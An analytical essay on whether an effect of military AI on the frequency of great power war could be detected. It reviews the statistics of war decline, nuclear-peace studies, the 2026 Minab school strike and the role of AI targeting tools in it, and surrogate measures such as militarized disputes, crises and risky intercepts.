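The case for a decline becomes much stronger when researchers divide battle deaths by world population, which grew from about 1.65 billion in 1900 to 6.07 billion in 2000. A war that killed 100,000 soldiers would have killed 6.1 of every 100,000 people alive in 1900 but only 1.6 in 2000, a rate almost four times lower.

Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, shows how much the result depends on adjusting deaths for population. He took 570 interstate and civil wars from 1816 to 2007, tried every break year from 1859 to 1970, and estimated the probability that wars above various sizes had become a smaller share of all wars. With raw deaths, the average probability across his nine size thresholds never rose above 0.37. Every war on the list reaches the lowest threshold of 1,000 deaths, so the probability of a decline at that threshold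 is always zero, but leaving it out raises the peak to only about 0.42. With deaths per head, the average passed 0.66 for a break in 1940, stayed above that level for later years and was highest for 1947.

The Mars results change in the same way. After dividing by population, Spagat and colleagues find a significant slowdown even among wars that would kill more than about 200,000 soldiers today. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett had already found in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (2006) that a person's risk of dying in battle fell after the Second World War and again after the Cold War.

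Clauset objects that dividing by population assumes every person in the world adds equally to the amount of war. He points out that, under this assumption, a doubling of Canada's population would imply more violence in a war in Yemen. Since the world's population has grown so much, dividing by it will nearly always make war appear to decline, even if the process that produces wars has stayed the same.

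Spagat and colleagues defend measuring war deaths per head by comparing war to murder. In 2018 India had more than 12 times as many homicides as El Salvador but less than a sixteenth of the homicide rate, and both facts are useful. This defends the measure well, but the two sides are answering different questions. Deaths per head measure the risk to a randomly chosen person, which is what Pinker's thesis is mostly about. Determining whether states have become less likely to start or escalate wars requires a theory of how population affects war, and that effect is probably not exactly proportional.

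Richardson's model implied that the number of wars should grow with world population raised to the power 0.57, so if population nearly quadrupled, the number of wars would roughly double. He saw no such increase between 1820 and 1949, and took this as a suggestion, though not proof, that people had become less warlike. Under his model, the number of wars should be adjusted for population, but less than proportionally.

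Dividing deaths by population can also distort the search for a break's date. In simulations by Fagan and colleagues, a sharp change in population near a real break could hide it or create a false one elsewhere. When they divided the COW deaths by population, extra candidate breaks appeared in 1883 and 1994, along with a second one in the 1950s that they attribute to population growth.

Raw death counts seem more relevant to the risk of great power war than deaths relative to world population, because a war that kills 20 million people is no smaller a disaster when the population is larger.

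### What a failed test shows

Clauset could not reject the hypothesis of no change, and neither could Spagat and colleagues for the largest wars. Fagan and colleagues report that Spagat and Pinker criticized Cirillo and Taleb for treating such a result as evidence that nothing had changed, when they had not directly compared the periods before and after the Second World War.

Spagat and colleagues calculated the statistical power of their test, given 61 years of data after 1950. For wars above the median size, the test has less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent drop in the rate of wars. It would probably detect a drop of 40 or 50 percent. It would probably miss a drop of 10 or 20 percent, even if the original rate were 1.5 wars a year, the nineteenth-century rate for wars of all sizes.

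By the same calculation, the test is much less likely to detect a drop in the rate of the largest wars. At the earlier rate, 61 years should include about four wars with more than 100,000 killed. The result would be significant by their standard only if there were none. If the true rate had halved, the chance of that would be 13 percent.

Clauset's data have a similar problem. At the rate before 1946, the next 58 years should have brought nine large wars, and the period would count as unusually quiet at the 5 percent level only if it had three or fewer. If the rate had halved, a test at that level would miss the change about two times in three. Clauset says that his small sample lowers the power of any test, but he also concludes that the probability of a large war "appears to have remained constant", which is more than the test can support.

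Likelihood ratios make better use of these counts. Five large wars after 1945 are about 2.8 times as probable if the rate halved as if it stayed the same. In the Mars data, four wars with more than 100,000 killed are about twice as probable if the rate stayed the same as if it halved. The two lists use different size thresholds and support opposite conclusions, but both are weak evidence. People who already thought the risk of large wars had probably fallen, and people who doubted it, can reasonably keep their views.

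### Consequences for a test of AI

The researchers in this dispute mostly made defensible choices, and those choices determined what they found. Anyone who wants to test for an effect of AI should therefore write down now, before the wars happen, which list of wars to use, how large a war must be to count, whether to divide by population, when the AI period begins, and how large a change to look for.

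The starting date will be the hardest to settle. The Second World War ended in a particular year, but armies and governments are adopting AI gradually and at different speeds. An analyst in 2060 could plausibly argue for 2012, 2022 or the year some army first relied on AI to select targets. Searching the war data for the date won't help much, because at the recent Mars rate of 0.8 wars a year, 30 years would bring about 24 conventional wars, fewer than in the shortest segments that Fagan and colleagues tried.

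The list of wars needs to be consistent as well as complete. COW and Mars show opposite trends in the frequency of war, mainly because their compilers counted different nineteenth-century wars. AI could make counts of recent wars inconsistent with earlier ones. If compilers use it to search news reports in hundreds of languages, they will probably find small wars they would once have missed, and the list will show a rise in conflict that didn't happen.

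The unresolved dispute also leaves an AI test without an agreed baseline. If AI pushed the rate of conventional wars from 0.8 a year back up to the pre-1950 average of 1.34, there would be about 40 wars in 30 years. An analyst who believes in the post-1950 decline would expect 24 and put the chance of 40 or more at about 1 in 500. An analyst who believes the rate has been constant since 1800 would use the average for the whole period, expect 36, and find 40 unremarkable.

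## Why a detected change would not show that AI caused it

If the rate of great power war doubled and the war lists eventually showed it, an analyst would know that something had changed. To attribute the increase to AI, the analyst would also have to know how many wars would have broken out without AI, which nobody can observe.

Medical researchers can test whether a drug causes a change by giving it to some patients and not to others. This works because of four conditions, none of which holds for AI and war: the researchers know when the treatment started, the two groups are alike, nothing else happens to only one group, and one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient.

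### Why there is no clean comparison

Even a single AI tool in a single country has no clear start date. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting tool, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Baptist News Global's *AI goes to war and schoolchildren are dead* dates the initiative behind it to mid-2017, and RTÉ reports that the tool helped with airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The public still knows little about which military decisions the Pentagon automates (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

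Deciding which military use of AI to date is also difficult. Erskine and Miller, in *Computer Says, "War"*, distinguish automated self-defense, in which a machine responds to an attack, from decision-support tools that inform leaders. A country could adopt one long before the other.

There is also no comparison group of great powers without military AI. The United States, China and Russia are all adopting it, so every pair of them will have it, and there is only one international system to observe.

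China's rise is only one of several changes happening alongside the development of AI. China is also expanding its nuclear arsenal, some governments are reconsidering their promises not to build nuclear weapons, and alliances and trade are shifting. If three such changes each raised the risk of war by 25 percent, together they would nearly double it (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is 1.95), even if AI had no effect. A doubled war count would be about as likely in that case as if AI alone had doubled the risk (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it would be almost no evidence about the cause.

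Analysts usually adjust for the other changes statistically, but some of those changes may be partly effects of AI. Suppose competition over AI reduces trade between the United States and China, and less trade makes war more likely. Holding trade constant would remove that part of AI's effect from the estimate, while leaving trade unadjusted would attribute to AI the added risk from declines in trade that had other causes. To choose correctly, an analyst would already have to know why trade fell.

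Rivalries also affect one another, as United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* notes. If American AI frightens China into building more missiles, India may respond, and then Pakistan. American AI would then have affected the India–Pakistan rivalry even if neither country had any AI.

### Two designs that researchers could try

The most promising approach is to compare many pairs of states, including middle powers, according to how much military AI they use. This gives far more cases than great power wars do, and the comparison could measure disputes short of war. But it would not show that AI caused any difference in disputes, because states do not adopt weapons at random.

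If governments that feel threatened are more likely to adopt AI, it will appear to raise the risk of conflict even when it has no effect. Suppose that, of 100 pairs of states, 20 are rivals with a 5 percent annual chance of a dispute and 80 are calm pairs with a 0.5 percent chance. If 15 of the rival pairs and 8 of the calm pairs adopt AI, and it has no effect, the adopters will average 3.4 disputes per 100 pair-years and the others 0.8, so AI would appear to have quadrupled the risk. Adjusting for past disputes would help, but governments also act on secret intelligence about future threats, which no dataset contains.

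Comparing the same states before and after they adopt AI controls for fixed differences between them, such as geography and old grievances, but not for the reasons they adopted it when they did. A Pentagon official told the conference Harper covered that Maven's user base doubled after the war on Iran began. In that case war increased the use of AI, but a dataset with one entry per year would show more AI and more war in 2026 without showing which came first. The bias can also go the other way. If a government buys AI at the height of a crisis and the crisis then fades, as most do, AI will appear to have made peace more likely.

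Spillovers distort both designs, because AI can also change the risk in pairs that don't use it. If AI doubled the risk in pairs that use it and raised it by half in all other pairs, the comparison would show an increase of only a third. If AI doubled the risk in all pairs, the comparison would show no effect. And if AI deterred attacks on its users but pushed aggressors toward weaker targets, the comparison would show a benefit even if the total number of wars stayed the same.

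These designs are still worth attempting because they could rule out a very large effect on disputes between middle powers. Applying the results to the United States and China would require assuming that AI affects them in the same way, which data on middle powers could not confirm. Time is also short, because software spreads easily and there may soon be no rivals without military AI left to compare. Researchers studying nuclear weapons can still find pairs of rivals without them, because few countries have ever had them.

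### The dispute over nuclear weapons and peace

Researchers still disagree about how nuclear weapons have affected the frequency of war, even though nuclear weapons should be a much easier case than AI. Few states have them, tests are hard to hide, and historians know roughly when each arsenal appeared.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states across the international system, using records of militarized disputes. It found that the odds of war fell steeply when both states had nuclear weapons and rose when only one did. Pairs with two nuclear states also took more risks in minor disputes, as the stability–instability paradox predicts.

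Bell and Miller repeated the analysis in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation shows the critical necessity of reviewing* (2013) and found a computational error that had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), their full article, says the earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. At that rate, a pair that would otherwise fight once in 200 years would fight once in 540 million years. Using methods they considered more appropriate and controlling for earlier conflict, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in wars or minor disputes for pairs of nuclear states. Pairs with one nuclear state had minor disputes more often but did not have more wars.

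*Does the bomb really embolden* then reanalyzed their data and again reversed much of the result. It found a robust deterrent effect but only fragile evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive. The earlier findings had depended on including every pair of states in the world and pooling them as if they were basically alike.

Data from *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) show why this matters. The paper scores conflict between states each year from 1954 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 6. The last three rows below are examples from the group in which both states had nuclear weapons.

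| Pairs of states | Pair-years | Average conflict level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has nuclear weapons | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One has them | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both have them | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| India and Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States and China | 47 | 1.09 |
| Britain and France | 51 | 0.00 |

Nuclear pairs of states have more than ten times as much conflict as non-nuclear pairs. This doesn't show that nuclear weapons cause conflict, because most non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have no reason to fight, and states often build nuclear weapons because they already have a dangerous enemy. India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter of all the conflict in the nuclear group, but under 2 percent of its pair-years.

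When wars are so rare, a finding can depend on the choice of comparison group and on whether one border clash counts as a war. AUSA's *Risking Nuclear Escalation* counts only two direct conflicts between nuclear powers, the Chinese–Soviet border fighting of 1969 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. Only Kargil passes the usual threshold of 1,000 deaths for a war, and it does so narrowly. That makes one war in 1,115 pair-years. At 0.5 percent a year, roughly the rate for great powers in Siverson and Ward's tables, we would expect between five and six wars, and the chance of one or none is about 2.5 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, which would suit a comparison group with many allies in it, the chance is 69 percent. If 1969 also counts as a war, the chance of so few wars at the 0.5 percent rate rises from 2.5 to 8 percent, and the result is no longer statistically significant.

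Bailo and Goldsmith tried to build a better comparison using synthetic control. They weighted other pairs of states with a similar history of conflict so that their combined record matched that of India and Pakistan before both had nuclear weapons. They used the combined record in later years to estimate how much conflict India and Pakistan would have had without the weapons. They did the same for China and India and for the United States and North Korea, and conflict rose above the estimate only for India and Pakistan. This is the most convincing design in the dispute, but it can't separate the effect of nuclear weapons from the effect of another change in the same rivalry at about the same time. An insurgency broke out in Kashmir shortly before Pakistan got its weapons.

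Even the dates when countries acquired nuclear weapons are uncertain. Bailo and Goldsmith count Pakistan as nuclear from 1990, eight years before its tests. An American secretary of state said in 2002 that North Korea had probably had nuclear weapons for years. North Korea first tested one in 2006 and did not convincingly show that it could put one on a missile until 2013.

Some researchers think earlier studies measured the wrong thing. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, argues that the important variable is whether either side has an incentive to strike first, rather than whether both have nuclear weapons. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, blame the mixed results on datasets that omit indirect conflicts. When they include these, pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. Both suggestions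 are reasonable, but with each new definition, researchers have another way to reach a different answer. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, found that another prominent result, that the side with the larger arsenal tends to win crises, was extremely sensitive to such choices.

Nuclear weapons probably do make great powers more reluctant to fight each other, but the case for this rests mostly on the logic of deterrence and on how leaders have behaved in crises. Regressions have added little to it. There is no reason to expect them to do better with AI, because its adoption is harder to date and it has far more users.

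### What caused the strike on the school in Minab?

A single event should be easier to explain than a statistical change, because investigators can interview people and read records. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

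The evidence that the United States carried out the attack is very strong. The investigative group Bellingcat matched a video of the attack to satellite images, according to PolitiFact, and the video showed a Tomahawk missile, which no other country fighting in the war had. The immediate error is also fairly clear. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school stood beside an Iranian naval base and had once been part of it, but satellite images showed a fence between the two by 2016.

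AI's role is much less clear. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI might have prevented the error, because even an internet search would have found the school.

In September, a Bloomberg investigation gave a different account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), the military entered the site in Maven as a naval facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff trusted the system too much and expected it to flag outdated records. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software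 was at fault.

The New Arab, citing CNN's sources, reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". The other account suggests the opposite failure, that people relied on a machine for a warning it didn't give, though the two accounts may concern different software or different people.

Reports differ even about what each AI system did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

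Many other factors contributed. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on such a team reviewed the site before the launch. Political leaders wanted an overwhelming first day, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years.

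A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999. The CIA relied on outdated maps and gave the military the wrong building in Belgrade as a target. The resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. Bad data and poor checking are therefore enough to cause such a strike.

AI could still have made one more likely. Suppose one entry in every thousand on a target list is wrong. A military that can process 100 targets a day should expect a wrong one about every ten days, and one that can process 1,000 should expect one every day. The software would have made no individual target more likely to be wrong. So "did AI cause it?" combines several questions. The school would probably have been on the list without Maven. Whether someone would have checked it on a slower day is uncertain, and better software might well have caught the error. (A person familiar with Palantir's work told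 Bloomberg that checks added since the strike have already found anomalies.)

It seems most likely that old data created the error and that speed and misplaced trust removed a chance to catch it. This explanation relies heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom have careers or contracts to protect. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings, and EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

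### What an investigation can establish

Such an account relies on process tracing, in which a researcher follows the chain of decisions that led to one event and asks at each step which explanation best predicts the evidence. The Tomahawk video was decisive because it was very unlikely unless the United States had fired the missile. The outdated data would be about as likely whether or not AI contributed, so finding them is little evidence of whether AI played a part. Maven's logs would be more useful because they could show whether an alert appeared, how long a reviewer spent on the site, and whether anyone opened the satellite images.

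If great powers went to war, the same method could identify which route led to the war, which counting wars cannot do. Investigators might find that a president ordered an attack after reading an AI system's forecast, or that automated weapons exchanged fire before any commander knew. They would need only one war, and they could separate the effect of AI from that of China's rise by asking what the decision-makers knew and feared.

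But they would need the documents. In the Kargil War, India kept its forces from crossing the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. According to Bailo and Goldsmith, one leading scholar, Paul Kapur, attributed this restraint mainly to concern for world opinion, while another, Sumit Ganguly, credited Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The available evidence could not settle the disagreement. An early study of the war, *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, predicted that firmer conclusions about the role of nuclear weapons would be possible only once official documents became available. With AI, the important records may be software logs that a company owns or that nobody thought to keep. Governments could require militaries to preserve these logs now, at little cost.

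Process tracing can't show whether AI makes war more likely overall. If AI caused one war and prevented two, investigators would find the one it caused, because there would be no war to investigate in the other two cases. They can reduce this bias by studying crises that ended peacefully as closely as those that led to war, and by choosing which crises to study before they know what part AI played.

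## Disputes, crises and smaller wars as substitutes

Great powers have far more disputes and crises with each other than wars, so an analyst could count those instead and hope to see an effect of AI within years. Medical researchers often use a similar substitute, called a surrogate outcome. A drug meant to prevent deaths may take many years to show an effect on deaths, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure.

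Surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, on about 1,500 patients, after checking that the drugs suppressed each patient's irregular beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. Irregular beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways that the surrogate did not measure.

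A surrogate for great power war must therefore meet four conditions, and no existing measure meets them all. It must predict great power war. AI must affect the risk of war largely through the surrogate, because any effect that bypasses it will go unmeasured. The events it counts must be common enough for a change to show within a decade or two, and compilers must record them the same way throughout.

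### Militarized disputes

The obvious candidate for a substitute is the militarized interstate dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers 1816 to 2014. *The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2012) reports 107 wars, 1,553 uses of force short of war, 569 displays of force and 103 threats in an earlier version that ends in 2001, so about one dispute in 22 was a war.

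Many of the others were very minor. In May 1997 Canada seized four American fishing boats in a quarrel over salmon, and released them after the captains paid a fine. Gleditsch and Pickering point out that the dataset classes this as a use of force, the level just below war. Only 313 of the 1,553 uses of force involved any recorded deaths.

The dataset also contains many mistakes. For *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*, Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years trying to trace every dispute to the historical record. They recommended dropping 251 cases, over 10 percent of the total, and could not find 19 disputes. The dataset's maintainers replied in *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020) that they agreed with about 76 percent of the recommended drops and merges.

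Two of the critics then released their own version, which covers the same years. *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Data Set* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) lists 1,881 confrontations in it. Nobody died in 1,303 of them, and between 79 (using low estimates of deaths) and 99 (using high estimates) killed at least 1,000 soldiers. That is 4 or 5 percent, so at least the share of disputes that become wars is about the same in both versions.

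The Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID) dataset is inconsistent about what counts as a dispute. Most entries record one state acting against another, but some record a state acting against private citizens, such as fishermen, whose government then protested. *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816–2001* (Gibler and Little, 2017) found that most analyses are biased when they combine the two types, and that restricting the data to disputes with deaths does not fix the problem.

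A single campaign can also inflate the count. According to Gibler, 84 disputes, almost 4 percent of the total, were attacks on shipping during the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. A government that sent cheap drones against merchant ships for a year could add dozens of disputes to the list without starting a new quarrel.

For dispute outcomes, the change of method is more worrying than the errors. The compilers relied on news stories for the disputes of 2002 to 2010. Gibler and Miller (2023) report in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* that victories are four times less likely in those years than before, and stalemates one and a half times more likely. Anyone who took these figures at face value would conclude that states won disputes far less often in the decade before modern AI.

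### Do disputes and arms races come before war?

Almost every war begins as a dispute, and Senese and Vasquez (2005) argue in *Assessing the Steps to War* that pairs of states with more disputes are also more likely to go to war. In the sequence they describe, two states quarrel over territory, make alliances, have repeated disputes and build up their forces against each other, and the probability of war rises with each step. Their later book, *The Steps to War*, uses disputes from 1816 to 2001 and finds that the likelihood of war increases significantly as these factors combine.

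Rivals return to fighting quickly. Okamoto and colleagues found that the gaps between disputes follow a power law, which implies that half of the gaps lasting between about 250 days and 55 years are shorter than roughly three years. But this shows only that disputes predict more disputes, and it is harder to establish that they predict war.

Researchers have argued longest about arms races, and their estimates of the effect differ widely. The political scientist Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that 23 of 28 disputes preceded by an arms race became wars (82 percent), compared with 3 of 71 without one (4 percent). Much of this gap arose because he had split the two World Wars into many separate pairs of states. When Paul Diehl redid the count in 1983, he found that 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race led to war (23 percent), compared with 9 of 73 others (12 percent). Miller (2025) describes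 this as basically a null relationship.

In Diehl's data, war was 1.9 times as likely after an arms race, but with only 13 arms races the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 6, which is too wide to show whether war is more or less likely after an arms race. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reexamined Wallace's and Diehl's cases and found a positive and significant relationship between arms races and escalation whichever measure of arms races or set of disputes she used. Removing the controversial World War pairs did not change this much. She also found that many of the arms races that had supposedly ended peacefully were between states that went to war within five years. Her results make it likely that arms races do precede escalation, but the size of the effect could be anywhere between Diehl's twofold and Wallace's twentyfold.

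In a review of *The Steps to War*, Slantchev objects that states may arm and seek allies because they already expect to fight. He also notes that one of the book's tests ignores the order of events, so it cannot distinguish pairs of states that armed before fighting from those that armed afterwards. The historical study *Anticipating War?* (2016) finds that states do anticipate war, but describes this as theoretically trivial where the war grows out of an existing territorial conflict.

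The objection hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters a great deal for measuring the effect of AI. If governments arm when they see a war coming, arming is a useful warning whether or not it causes war. But governments are now buying military AI partly because it is new and their rivals are buying it, so they may arm more without expecting war any more than before. That would weaken the old link between arming and war just as analysts began to rely on it.

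### How much sooner a change would show

Suppose the great powers had four disputes a year before AI, and AI raises this by half, to six. Over eight years, the expected number of disputes is 32 at the old rate and 48 at the new one. A significant result at the 5 percent level requires at least 43 disputes, and the chance of seeing that many at the new rate is 78 percent, close to the usual standard of 80 percent. So a 50 percent rise in disputes is detectable in about eight years. The same proportional rise in systemic wars, from a 2 percent to a 3 percent chance a year, would take about 1,600 years to detect, because such wars are 200 times rarer than disputes.

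This is a very large gain, but the assumption of four disputes a year is generous. Harrison and Wolf count an average of 38 pairwise conflicts a year from 1992 to 2001 that involved at least a display of force. The United States accounted for 10.8 percent of these, or about four a year against all opponents, including small states. If the great powers had only one dispute a year with each other, the wait would be 32 years.

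Bringing the measure closer to war makes the events rarer. An analyst could exclude disputes over salmon, for example, by counting only disputes in which somebody died. These make up 31 percent of Gibler and Miller's confrontations, and if the same share held among great powers, the eight years would become 26.

Disputes also cluster, which the Poisson model ignores. In an earlier version of *The Frequency of Wars*, Harrison and Wolf (2011) found that about half of any departure from the trend in one year carries over into the next. At that rate, the variance of a long count is about (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 3 times what the Poisson model implies. If great power disputes behaved the same way, the wait would grow from 8 years to about 24, which is still within a working life.

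### When disputes rise and war becomes less likely

The annual rate of war equals the number of disputes per year times the probability that a dispute escalates to war. If there are four disputes a year and the modern baseline for great power war is 5 percent a year, each dispute has a 1.25 percent chance of escalating to war.

Cheap drones and better information could push the number of disputes and the probability of escalation in opposite directions, as in the earlier example where the two changes cancelled out. If disputes rose by only half, to six a year, while the probability of escalation halved, the annual rate of war would fall by a quarter, to 3.75 percent. An analyst who watched only disputes would wrongly conclude after eight years that AI was making war more likely. Less secure nuclear retaliation could cause the opposite mistake.

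Directly tracking the probability that a dispute escalates to war does not help, because estimating it still requires observing wars. Detecting whether that probability had halved from 1.25 percent would take about 1,550 disputes, or roughly 260 years at six disputes a year.

Some known causes of conflict behave like this. Slantchev reports that in Senese and Vasquez's data, close neighbors are more likely to have disputes, but those disputes are less likely to become wars. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* (Choi 2024) has estimates that fit the same pattern. Being neighbors multiplies the odds that one state starts a dispute with another by about 41, and the odds that it starts a war by about 14. Using disputes as a surrogate for wars would therefore get the direction right but overstate the effect on the odds of war about threefold.

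The estimated effects of democracy on disputes and wars match less closely. In the same models, more democratic states start significantly fewer disputes, but the estimate for starting wars is slightly positive and not statistically significant. The two estimates differ by much more than their margins of error would suggest.

Choi challenged a theory that a state is less aggressive when it trades heavily with its opponent's allies. The original study tested the theory only on disputes and on disputes with deaths, and found support in both. Choi repeated the test on wars, found no significant effect, and concluded that this kind of trade does nothing to prevent them. The war data are too sparse to support that conclusion. The estimated effect on war is eight times as large as the one on disputes, but it is so imprecise (−0.072, with a standard error of 0.045) that it is compatible both with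 no effect and with a large preventive one. Choi is right, though, that finding support in disputes did not establish that the theory holds for wars.

### Were wars becoming more frequent?

In 2011 the economic historians Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf argued that wars had become steadily more frequent since 1870. They used dispute data, in which the number of pairs of countries in militarized conflict rose by 2 percent a year, apart from the disturbance around the World Wars. That rate compounds to roughly a thirteenfold increase by 2001.

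By then the number of countries had also risen from fewer than 50 to more than 180, and the number of possible pairs from about 1,000 to over 17,000. Harrison and Wolf found that the share of possible pairs in conflict had no lasting trend and was lower at the end of the period than in the 1870s. They did not find this reassuring, because all those countries share one planet.

Gleditsch and Pickering replied that disputes are not wars. They counted interstate wars and found no increase, and a count of international crises was falling. They objected to how the dataset turns events into disputes. Once a war begins, the compilers stop counting new incidents between the same enemies. As a result, each World War has a single main entry, while the Spratly Islands, about five square kilometers of land in the South China Sea, have twelve. They also suspected that much of the rise in disputes came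 from better news coverage, because few people in 1880 would have recorded a border violation that led to nothing.

Harrison and Wolf conceded that "war" had been the wrong word but defended the trend. They pointed out that the Second World War appears in at least 30 related disputes, and that their method counts it as 155 pairs. Some events without recorded deaths were also very serious, including Germany's occupation of Czechoslovakia. They had a good answer to the objection about news coverage. If old sources had missed minor disputes, those disputes should make up a small share of the nineteenth-century total, but their share was higher then than later.

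Gleditsch and Pickering were right on the main point, but their evidence for a decline in war is weaker than their title suggests, because the straight-line trend in their war count is only slightly downward and not statistically significant. The exchange does show that for 130 years disputes multiplied while wars did not. Clauset (2020) cites Harrison and Wolf among several studies that can reach opposite conclusions about the trend because they choose different conflicts and variables. Gleditsch and Pickering noted that if the rise in disputes is real, a dispute must have become much less likely to end in war.

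This history is also a problem for the eight-year test. If disputes were already rising by 2 percent a year for other reasons, they would rise by 49 percent in 20 years even if AI had no effect. An analyst would have to subtract that trend first, but Harrison and Wolf's critics would not accept that it exists.

### International crises

A crisis is a better surrogate than a dispute in one respect, because a crisis by definition involves a heightened chance of fighting. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* lists 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, about five a year worldwide. The definition excludes most trivial events. Gleditsch and Pickering found only two fishing disputes in an earlier version, both "cod wars" between Britain and Iceland in which national leaders had made explicit demands.

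Crises have also tracked war more closely than disputes have. In Gleditsch and Pickering's comparison, crises and interstate wars both declined while disputes multiplied, though one shared trend is only modest evidence. *Alliances, Arms Buildups and Recurrent Conflict* tests a model that links repeated crises, alliances and military buildups to the outbreak of war in individual rivalries between 1919 and 1995, and reports substantial support for it.

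But crises between great powers are too rare to show a change quickly. If they made up a tenth of the world's crises, there would be one every two years, and a 50 percent rise in their frequency would take about 65 years to detect. The data also stop in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. Updating them is slow, partly because the compilers have to judge what each government believed at the time. An earlier analysis of the crises up to 1994 found 109 in which only one side thought it was in a crisis.

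AI could change those beliefs without changing the danger. If warning systems alerted leaders to troop movements they would once have missed, the list might include more crises even as surprise attacks became less common. A plain count also gives the Cuban Missile Crisis the same weight as a dispute over cod fishing, so an analyst should at least separate crises by how serious the threat was.

### Smaller wars

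Wars between any two states may be the most natural substitute, since several great power wars began as smaller ones. The First World War started with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, and China entered the Korean War four months after the North invaded the South. But going by Siverson and Ward's count and the Correlates of War list, perhaps only one interstate war in ten had great powers on both sides, either from the start or after it spread.

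At the old rate of interstate wars, an analyst could detect a doubling in about 17 years and a 50 percent rise in about 60. The count of interstate wars is also the most current of the formal measures, because the Uppsala program updates it every year, and researchers argue less about what counts as a war than about what counts as a dispute.

The weakness of using small wars as a substitute is that AI may affect them differently from great power wars. A middle power that can buy thousands of cheap drones may be more willing to attack a neighbor, but this has little to do with whether the United States and China would fight. Nuclear weapons restrain the great powers but not most of the states that fight small wars. A doubling of interstate wars would be a good reason to worry about wars like the one in Ukraine and about great powers getting drawn into them, but much weaker evidence about a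 direct attack by one great power on another.

### Dangerous encounters at sea and in the air

Warships and military aircraft from rival great powers often meet, sometimes dangerously. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American planes in two years, more than in the decade before. At a base rate of 90 a year, a 50 percent rise would be detectable in about four months.

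This measure is by far the fastest, but it probably has the weakest link to war. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, China held the American crew for eleven days, and both governments then let the matter drop. American and Soviet forces had many such encounters during the Cold War without going to war over them.

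Governments can also order more or fewer of these encounters. The Pentagon later reported fewer risky intercepts from late 2023, around the time Presidents Biden and Xi met and agreed to restore military contacts. Pilots had probably received new instructions. The drop may reflect better relations, but it would hide any effect of AI. And the public knows about the 180 intercepts only because the Pentagon chose to release the number. Governments will publish more incidents when they want to embarrass a rival and fewer when they want a summit.

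In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. Nobody was aboard, so there was no death to retaliate for. If drones replace crewed patrols, collisions may become more common but individually less dangerous.

The table puts these measures on the same scale. The waits use the Poisson model and make no allowance for clustering.

| Measure | Events per year | Data end | Wait to detect a 50% rise |
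|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft | 90 | Irregular releases | 4 months |
| Disputes between great powers | 4 (assumed) | 2014 | 8 years |
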